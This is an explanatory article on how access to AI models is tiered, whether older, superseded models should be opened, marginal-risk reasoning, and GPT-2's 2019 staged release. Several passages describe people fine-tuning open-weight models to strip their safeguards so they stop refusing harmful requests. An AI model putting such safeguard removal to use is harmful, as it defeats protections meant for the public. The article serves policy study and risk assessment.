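# Loosening access to older AI models as newer ones overtake them

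## Levels of access and what it means for a model to be superseded

Companies that train large AI models decide who may use each one and how. They keep some models internal, offer some through a chat window or a paid service, and let anyone download and keep others for free. Developers are usually strictest with frontier models, the most capable at a given date, partly to protect their business and partly because a stronger model could do more damage if misused. Within a year or two, the developer releases a successor, rivals catch up, and the old restrictions cover a model that many others outperform. It is an open question in AI governance whether the restrictions should loosen at that point, and what date, event or test should decide it.

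### Weights and hosting

A developer mainly guards a file of weights, the learned numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through servers belonging to its developer or a partner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, calls the common label "open source" inaccurate for most open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code and data.

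With a closed model, users send requests to a server that the host controls, and the server runs the weights and returns only the answer. A repair on the server reaches all users at once. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this arrangement also lets the developer monitor use, cap the number of requests, notice unusual activity, cut off an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

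The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy, which runs on somebody else's machine. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The safeguards are also weaker, because a user can leave out any filter that normally runs alongside the model and can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on chosen examples, so that it stops refusing harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

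Two withdrawals show the difference in practice. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to block foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it suspended both models for every user, and access resumed on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

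In 2024, Microsoft's researchers deleted WizardLM 2, an open-weight model, a few hours after publishing it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model by then and put it back up on GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing code and models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from the big sites as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but someone determined will find another copy.

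### The steps from closed to open

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued for years against treating release as a choice between open and closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, based on systems released between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, where the developer also releases the training data and code. More open levels let outsiders audit and study a system more thoroughly, but give the developer less control over how they use it.

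Staged release, one of the six levels, means publishing a model or family of models in planned steps, with time for study between them. It is more a way of moving along the gradient than a place on it. Solaiman classifies GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as a staged release because it first came out that way, but notes that it may count as downloadable today. Her gradient places each system by its initial release, though access can change later.

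She also separates how much of a system people can access from who can access it, two choices that a single scale combines. Both matter for an ageing model, as does whether the developer can reverse the decision, so the following division is finer than hers.

| Access level | What the user gains | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff can use the model in their own work; outsiders get nothing | Yes |
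| Vetted partners | Approved organisations can use a model that the public cannot | Yes, by closing their accounts |
| Public chat | Anyone can type a request and read the answer, with no technical skill | Yes |
| Programming interface (API) | Software can send requests, so firms can build products and researchers can run tests in bulk | Yes, though software that depends on the model stops working |
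| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Customers can adapt the model to their own task without holding the weights | Yes, and the adapted versions can go with it |
| Weights for selected researchers | A chosen group can inspect, run and alter the model on its own machines | Only if every recipient deletes the file and nobody has passed it on |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | Anyone can download and alter the model, within limits on, for example, commercial use | No |
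| Open weights, permissive licence | Anyone can also build and sell products on it, with almost no conditions | No |

Examples of vetted access are easy to find in computer security, where the skills defenders use to find vulnerabilities also help attackers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved defenders working in explicitly authorised engagements. Users must set up Daybreak before their first request to GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI added in November 2026.

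OpenAI is withdrawing one level of access, fine-tuning on its servers. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used self-serve fine-tuning could no longer start after 7 May 2026. In July, OpenAI also closed it to organisations that had not recently run a fine-tuned model. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

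This level is riskier than its place among the reversible ones suggests. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning can override a closed model's safety training too, sometimes without the customer intending it. The developer can at least see the fine-tuning job and stop it, but withdrawing access does not undo any harm a user has already done.

The dividing line falls just below the fine-tuning row, where the developer starts handing over the weights themselves. Giving weights only to selected researchers creates a barrier, but Solaiman judges this unreliable as a technical control, since recipients can share a login or send the file to a colleague. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, with hosted access first and the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

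Gates vary widely in what they require. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) explains that Hugging Face users can often get access to a gated model by agreeing to share a username and email address, while some models require more information or acceptance of particular terms. The lightest gates keep out almost no one, so a model behind one is open-weight for most purposes.

The two kinds of open licence differ in what users may lawfully do, which matters much more to companies than to criminals. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive conditions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence, a short, permissive text that programmers have long used for ordinary software. Alibaba used permissive terms for the smaller models in its Qwen2 family and tighter terms for the larger ones. Solaiman and colleagues warn that customised licences can be hard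 to enforce. A developer that publishes weights under restrictive terms can loosen the licence later, but it cannot undo the publication.

### Available on paper, accessible in practice

An access level describes what a developer permits. Solaiman and colleagues call this availability and distinguish it from access, which depends on whether people can use the model. They divide access into three parts: resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill a user needs), and utility (whether the model does what a given user wants, for instance in that user's language).

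Their example on resourcing is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion weights. Stored at one byte per weight, it fills 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors. At about $25,000 each, eight processors cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Running the model at its original precision raises the cost of processors to about $300,000. OpenAI's closed GPT-4 was more accessible to a small laboratory in early 2025, because customers didn't need to buy hardware and paid $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $30 per million of output.

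Ease of use helps bad actors as well. In her talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) mentioned the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump building on 1 January 2025 after working on his plan with ChatGPT. She argued that a simple text box suits a person with no technical background. Publishing the weights of an enormous model might have done little to help someone like him.

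That does not make publishing a large model safe by default. Renting processors is cheaper than buying them, third parties host open-weight models for a fee, and one buyer with the hardware can serve many others. DeepSeek also trained small models to imitate R1, and one with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer. So access can widen while availability stays fixed, without any further decision by the developer. Newer models can also need more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would take roughly seven times the memory of the Llama model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore recommends recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted use, the publication of its weights, and the point at which a particular kind of user can run it.

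### Overtaken, retired, opened

Newer models can overtake a model, and its developer can retire it or open it to wider access. These events are easy to confuse, but each can happen without the others.

A model is superseded when its developer or others have clearly surpassed it, whether or not it is still available. This status depends on other models and involves no change to the model itself. For example, OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in place of GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, but GPT-5 is scheduled to stay available through the API until 11 December 2026.

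A retired model is one that its developer no longer offers for general use. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes the usual sequence: a model is active, then legacy (no more updates), then deprecated (it still works, but has a replacement and normally a closing date), and finally retired, after which requests fail. The company retires old models mainly to free up computers for new ones.

Retirement can be partial, and a developer can reverse it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after protests. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Programmers kept access through the API throughout, and OpenAI has scheduled the remaining main versions for removal from the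 API on 14 January 2027.

Estimates of how long closed models last differ somewhat. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) reproduces a census of 22 retirements at three providers, with a median of 16.4 months from release to retirement. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put the recent figure at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24 months. The shorter range looks too low for flagship models, since Claude Opus 4.1 lasted twelve months and GPT-5 will have lasted sixteen. A year or a little more seems a fair expectation.

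Models can be retired too soon for researchers who need to use the same one again. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers and found that 41.6 per cent involved a model whose retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication. Once a model is retired, nobody can rerun those experiments on it through the ordinary service. Open-weight models do not have this problem, since a laboratory can keep its own copy.

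Opening a model means publishing its weights, which a developer can do whether the model is new or old. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after hosted use began. Once newer models overtake an open-weight model, its developer can stop hosting and supporting it, but people who have downloaded the weights still have their copies.

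Access to a closed model usually shrinks once a newer model overtakes it, even if the developer had restricted the older model because of what it can do. On 5 November 2026, the day GPT-6 Cyber appeared, OpenAI announced that it would shut down an earlier security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview, and directed its users to the most capable cyber model available to them. The older model is due to close on 1 February 2027, and the notice does not offer it to a wider group. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but gives no date or condition.

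The main argument for loosening access to a model that has been overtaken concerns marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Whether and when being overtaken justifies looser access may well depend on the level of access, because a developer that restores an old model to its API can withdraw it the following week if the judgement proves wrong, but it cannot take back published weights.

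## Why the danger added by opening a model may fall as it ages

Someone who wants a developer to publish the weights of an overtaken model can argue roughly as follows:

1. People who would misuse the model can already download one that is just as good.
2. Defenders now have better models than this one, so they can stop attacks that they could not have stopped when it was new.
3. Years of use have shown what the model does, so publishing it is unlikely to bring surprises.
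4. Publishing it would still bring benefits.
5. Therefore the danger that publication adds falls as the model ages, and at some point the benefits exceed it.

The claims about misusers, defenders and experience rest on different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false. They all concern how much danger publishing a model adds, which can be small even when the model itself is quite dangerous.

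### Measuring the harm that a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) measures the marginal risk of intentional misuse but not of accidents. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the 2026 assessment, described broad agreement by January 2025 that people should judge openness by its marginal risk.

Suppose that publishing a model would cause 100 units of harm if nobody had a substitute. If 90 per cent of the people who would misuse it already have an equally capable model, they would cause 90 units of harm whether or not it was published. Publication would add only the 10 units caused by the remaining 10 per cent.

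This small answer depends on two assumptions. The first is that every misuser would do the same amount of damage. If the 10 per cent without a substitute would cause half of the total harm, publication adds 50 units. The second is that the substitute is exactly as useful as the new release. If it is only nine-tenths as useful to the people who have it, and harm rises in proportion to usefulness, they do 9 more units of damage with the new release, which raises the addition from 10 units to 19.

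Estimates of the added danger depend heavily on what the old model is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, repeats earlier advice to measure marginal risk against closed models or existing technology. For an overtaken model, the best closed model is a poor comparator, because almost any old model looks harmless next to it. A comparable open-weight model gives misusers an equal substitute once it is published, but a closed successor does not, because its host can still filter requests and close accounts.

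Kapoor and colleagues caution that the safeguards on closed models can also fail, so a fair comparison of open and closed models should consider how well those safeguards work in practice rather than assume that hosted access is safe.

### The six-step assessment

To stop people from arguing about "the risk of open models" in general, Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

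1. Identify the threat: who would do what, by what method and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of this harm already occurs without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open weights add to the harm, given what the assessor now knows about the existing harm and defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
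6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models for two threats and got opposite results. The first threat was automated searching for flaws in software, by anyone from a lone hacker to a state. Attackers had used automated tools for this long before language models, and one well-known tool, Metasploit, is free. Defenders can run the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and can pay outsiders who report them. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open-weight models, and judged the marginal risk low. In reaching that conclusion, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the most advanced tools and invest in using them.

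That verdict dates from February 2024 and should not be applied to current models. By 2026, AI agents could find previously undiscovered flaws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An assessor would have to redo the fourth and fifth steps with new evidence.

Kapoor and colleagues' other case was sexual images of real people made without consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram produced more than 100,000 of them using older techniques. Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk of open-weight image generators considerable. A user can fine-tune one to depict a particular person and share the tuned model, which people with no expertise can then use. Many of these generators run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible, though the authorities can pursue the tuned versions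 and websites can remove the images.

Publishing one more old image generator today might add little danger because earlier releases have already done so much damage, which is an uncomfortable feature of measuring only what a new release adds.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They stress that the studies were not necessarily wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists it as unclear how much additional risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones. A developer who wants to open an old model also usually has no good measurement showing that the added risk would be small.

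A completed assessment does not settle whether to publish the model. The method's designers acknowledge that it cannot weigh added risk against added benefit, covers only threats people have already thought of, and cannot make developers and online platforms coordinate.

### Testing the premises

The argument rests mostly on the premise that misusers already have an equal model. This is often plausible, since leading open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, but it may be true of some misusers and not others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources close to those of an AI developer. If the existing open-weight equal needs a rack of servers and the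 old model runs on a laptop, publishing the old model gives something new to people in the groups with fewer resources and little to anyone else.

A professional team can also strip the safeguards from a model and republish it for ordinary users to download. This can strengthen the case that opening an old model adds less danger, because its open-weight rivals may have been circulating in stripped form for months. But it also means an assessor cannot dismiss the danger of a release just because most people lack the skill to alter the model.

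Tse and colleagues hold that a release becomes unacceptable when the danger it creates exceeds what society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous to publish one year can be acceptable later if defences have improved. Defences do improve this way in some fields, but it is doubtful that they do in others. Software is the favourable case, because someone with a newer model can find and repair the flaws that an older model would find before an attacker exploits them. Even so, the newer model protects only the organisations that use it and install the repairs.

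Biology is much less favourable to defenders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence takes years. He treats Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, as close to the best that defenders can hope for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. If that is right, releasing a stronger model does little to make an older one safe, because defenders would still need vaccines, stockpiles and screening of DNA orders, which do not automatically come with a new model.

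Years of experience with a model provide useful evidence about its dangers. Users keep trying to get round a popular model's safeguards, and their successes show what it can do without them. Earlier tests also become easier to interpret once people can compare the predictions with events. But a closed model builds up this record under the developer's supervision, with its filters and refusals in place, and neither protection would last long once the weights were published. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers judge weights by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from them through fine-tuning, and that they test again whenever the mode of release changes. On this view, five years of hosted use without incident are no substitute for testing a deliberately altered copy, especially as later tools can improve an old model.

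### The benefits, and whether they age too

Researchers have the clearest reason to want the weights. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model produces its answers, often needs direct access to them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the safeguards on hosted models can also make some studies impossible. They cite a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and so needed a model without safety filters. With the weights, researchers can also repeat experiments after a model is retired, but they need the training data as well to trace a bias to its origin.

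Opening a model's weights benefits other companies commercially because they don't have to pay to train their own. Training Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million in computing power alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. A small company that downloads weights pays only to adapt and run them, and developers can tune a model for a language that its makers neglected. The report predicts more competition among companies that build applications, but is uncertain about the effect on those that train models, since a large firm can release free weights to make its own technology the standard. A hospital or a bank can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, without sending confidential records to another company.

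However, substitutes reduce these benefits along with the risks. If misusers can already download an equal model, so can the hospital, the bank and the small company. If publication would bring 100 units of benefit with no substitute available, but 90 per cent of legitimate users already have an equal model, it adds only about 10, as in the calculation for harm. A fair comparison therefore weighs the marginal risk against the marginal benefit, not the total benefit.

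Opening an overtaken model remains valuable for work that depends on that particular model. Nobody can repeat an experiment on GPT-4o with a Chinese model of similar ability, or use one to study how OpenAI's models changed over time. So the remaining case for opening such a model is mostly about research, and researchers may not need everyone else to have the weights too.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that if a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. The 2025 edition says that governments and institutions are likely to reach different conclusions about the same model.

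### The objection from a rising baseline

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five models come out in turn, each 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the total danger has risen by about 28 per cent (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). After fifteen such releases, it has more than doubled.

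The *International AI Safety Report* warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which an indefinite series of small increases in risk leads to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. The 2026 edition repeats the warning and adds that estimating the effect of even a single release is complex and depends on context.

This objection applies most directly to new open-weight models that go beyond all earlier ones. A model that is no more dangerous than something already public does not raise the baseline. But developers are likely to settle for a rough match, which leaves room for the 5 per cent. Releasing the comparison model may also have been a mistake. If one careless company publishes a dangerous model, every cautious company can cite marginal risk as an argument for doing the same.

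The usual reply is to combine marginal risk with a fixed ceiling on absolute risk. The 2025 report says that companies or regulators must set a stable threshold of tolerable risk before comparing additions against it. Suppose the danger starts at 100 and the ceiling is 120. Three releases that each add 5 per cent bring the danger to about 116. A fourth would bring it to about 122, so the developer has to withhold that model, even though it adds the same percentage as the others.

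Another reply is that the baseline need not rise if defences improve. If each release raises the danger by 5 per cent and better defences then cut it by 5 per cent, the two changes almost cancel out, since 1.05 × 0.95 is just under 1. The report makes the same point without numbers. This reply is fair only if somebody checks that the defences have improved. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has shifted the appropriate threshold for release, which would at least reveal a gradual rise that separate assessments had missed.

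A ceiling is straightforward to apply until someone publishes a model above it. Suppose a company holds an old closed model above the ceiling, and a rival publishes an equally capable one. On marginal risk alone, the company would have little reason not to publish its own model, but the ceiling would still forbid it.

Withholding an old model when a close equivalent is freely available deprives researchers of it and stops few attacks. But the equivalent may be harder to find next year if the large sites remove it, and a second model from a well-known developer would come with better documentation and more users. A limit on which models can be released also does little to restrain other companies if developers drop it whenever one company ignores it. These are reasons for some extra caution, but not for ignoring the equivalent model when judging the risk of releasing the old one.

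### Should open models trail the frontier?

People who accept the idea of marginal risk still disagree about how far open-weight models should stay behind closed ones. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Brooks argues that they should not have to trail at all. He describes an unspoken consensus among American companies, "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". For example, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss two days before its stronger closed model GPT-5, and Meta delayed its largest open-weight model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed.

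Brooks would permit powerful open-weight models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less costly means. Brooks argues that society can also block attacks at other points. For example, banks can stop payments and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. Keeping open-weight models behind the frontier would leave everyone else renting essential technology from a few firms, which Brooks calls "digital feudalism". The proposal still allows safeguards, including independent tests before release.

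If Brooks is right, developers mostly don't need to decide when to open an ageing model, because they could have opened it at the start. The weak point in this argument is its factual premise, which Brooks stated in August 2025, that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Six months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially. A default of openness that made sense for the models of 2025 needs new evidence to justify it for stronger ones.

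The technology industry publicly defended open-weight models in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 prompted this, as it approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. On 24 July, 25 companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. They concede that nobody can recall published weights, and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

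OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend, and the total had passed 270 by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign. The letter is a weaker statement than Brooks's essay, since a company can oppose a legal restriction on open weights without promising to publish its own. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Google and OpenAI offer mostly closed models. Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that open-weight models run on, and cloud companies rent them out. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but the number of signatories is poor evidence about the danger.

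Amodei replied within days that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted many of the letter's points about access and competition, but thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic has interests too, since it sells closed models. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) accused the company of inconsistency because it had made much the same argument as the letter on its own behalf when the US government restricted Fable 5 in June.

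Tse and colleagues defend a version of the middle position, openness behind the frontier. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that has a stake in the outcome because it publishes open-weight models. They would require the most intensive testing, with an outside audit, for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, standardised tests for those that match them, and only simplified evaluation for those well below them. An ageing model moves down this scale as the frontier advances.

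Used alone, such a scale would build in the rising baseline, because it measures how far a model trails the most advanced closed models, not how dangerous it is. Tse and colleagues guard against this with red lines, which are fixed descriptions of unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattack. If a model crosses one, the developer suspends its release pending a new evaluation, however far it trails the closed models.

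*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets a fixed limit: models above a certain level of danger should not have open weights, whatever else is already available. Under such a limit, age alone never qualifies a model for release. Better defences might, but only if "danger" means the harm a model could still do. If it means what the model is able to do, an old model that could help make a biological weapon stays closed even after a vaccine has been stockpiled.

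## GPT-2: a staged release from start to finish

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, its best language model, because it feared misuse, then published them after studying the danger for nine months. GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured by the number of weights, also called parameters. OpenAI released the sizes from smallest to largest so that it could see what people did with a weaker version before they had a stronger one.

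| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full size | What OpenAI published or shared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Code for generating text, but not the training code or data |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes; the two larger versions, for selected partners only |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release so far; a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
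| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text; an updated report |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some older accounts use those figures.

### What OpenAI feared

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), the full version could write a page or more of coherent text. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

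OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. People could already write such text by hand, so the main new danger was that GPT-2 would make it cheaper to produce.

OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but believed that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, likewise describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

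In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months and did not announce a series of releases. It introduced the phrase "staged release" in its May update, which MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described as a revised stance.

### The studies between releases

By August, OpenAI was working with four research partners to study versions of GPT-2. Cornell University examined how readers responded to the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon was building tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was measuring how well detectors could identify text from fine-tuned versions.

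In the first Cornell study, by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate a disinformation campaign, so the study tested GPT-2 with a human editor, not GPT-2 alone. In its August post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said that results like this had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

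In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase, 0.19 points, as a reason to publish the full model. But the increase looks small partly because OpenAI had already published the 774-million version. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version, the largest OpenAI had published before August. A staged release therefore creates its own rising baseline, since each stage makes the next look like a minor addition.

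The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They showed that the tuned models could generate propaganda for each one, so an extremist group with the right skills could do the same. They did not show that any group had done so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone. The researchers also found that detectors, although inaccurate on this kind of text, could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was generating it.

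OpenAI built its own detector by training an existing language model to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 had learned from. The detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. This difference has a large effect when people write most of the text being checked. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts are human-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990, so the share falls to about one in eleven.

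OpenAI concluded that the detector had to be combined with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as information about the account behind a post. It published the detector anyway, accepting that this would help some people evade it. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and fine-tuning a model made its output harder still.

Throughout this period, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. By November, it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no evidence of anyone writing code or instructions to do so, and no instances of it happening. This is fairly weak evidence that GPT-2 wasn't being misused, because OpenAI could not watch what people did with downloaded copies, and the detectors that might have revealed GPT-2's text online were not reliable enough. The company said that it could not be aware of every threat.

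### The copies

OpenAI's delay could last only until someone else published an equivalent model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich announced a plan to publish a copy of the full model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. The student had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version. The July date passed, and in August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size.

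Before the end of the month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, published the weights of a replica of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and rebuilt the training data by following links from Reddit. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues valued the cloud computing, which Google provided, at about $50,000. On most test texts, their model predicted the next word about as well as OpenAI's, as measured by perplexity.

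AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, cites the copy as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have replicated GPT-2 before defenders were ready. A state or a well-funded group could have done so. An ordinary spammer would have struggled to pay for $50,000 of computing, but the students' release removed that obstacle for everyone.

The students also published their own reconstruction of the training data that OpenAI had withheld. This dataset, OpenWebText, gained a new audience when chatbots became popular, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

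### Why each release went ahead

OpenAI named many things it would consider before each release, but no result that would definitely stop one. For the May release, it considered:

- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, and how much human help this took
- how soon others were likely to replicate the model and publish it
- evidence of misuse, and demonstrations of what misuse might look like
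- demand for the model for beneficial purposes
- advice from experts and others with a stake in the decision

OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter version was substantially less risky than the full model, and that many others could already train a model equal to the smaller version. The second judgement is an early example of reasoning about marginal risk, although OpenAI did not use the term.

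In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though VentureBeat reported the number as five. Nvidia had also trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the full GPT-2.

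By November, Middlebury had shown that people could tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, and the best detector still fell well short of the accuracy OpenAI had called for. OpenAI went ahead with the release anyway, citing the small rise in credibility and the lack of strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI also acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, but said it had continued with its "original staged release plan" to give the field a test case of the whole process. OpenAI called the plan "original", but the February announcement had not mentioned any later stages.

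By OpenAI's account, then, newer models overtaking GPT-2 did not determine the full model's release date. Replication had influenced OpenAI's decision in May, and the larger models probably made some difference in November. But if OpenAI had cared only about marginal risk, it could have published the full model soon after the Brown copy appeared, and it waited about two months longer. The wait probably did little to keep the full model's abilities from anyone who wanted them, but it gave OpenAI more time for research and avoided letting down developers who had adopted similar plans.

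### Arguments over the delay

Early critics complained that withholding the model hurt scientists who lacked the resources to replicate it. Others called the decision a publicity stunt. Cohen told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for identifying the text they generate.

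The first half of this claim is partly right. In May, OpenAI published roughly 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting, including the full model, so researchers could train a detector on its writing without the weights. But outsiders could not fine-tune the full model to test how well detectors worked on altered versions, which was one of the questions that most needed an answer. When OpenAI finally published the weights, it said it was doing so to help people detect GPT-2's output, which comes close to conceding Cohen's point.

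Withholding the weights may still have slowed replication. About six months passed before the Brown copy appeared, and several groups that could have published a large model chose not to. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large version of GPT-2, the makers of Grover held back their larger models, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version about as large as those already public. OpenAI had no power over these groups. Its example may have delayed replication more than withholding its own weights did, though the groups might have been cautious anyway.

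Some people defended the delay on its merits. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered the common criticism that Photoshop had long let people fake images without disaster, replying that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model, arguing that a proper analysis needs people from several fields.

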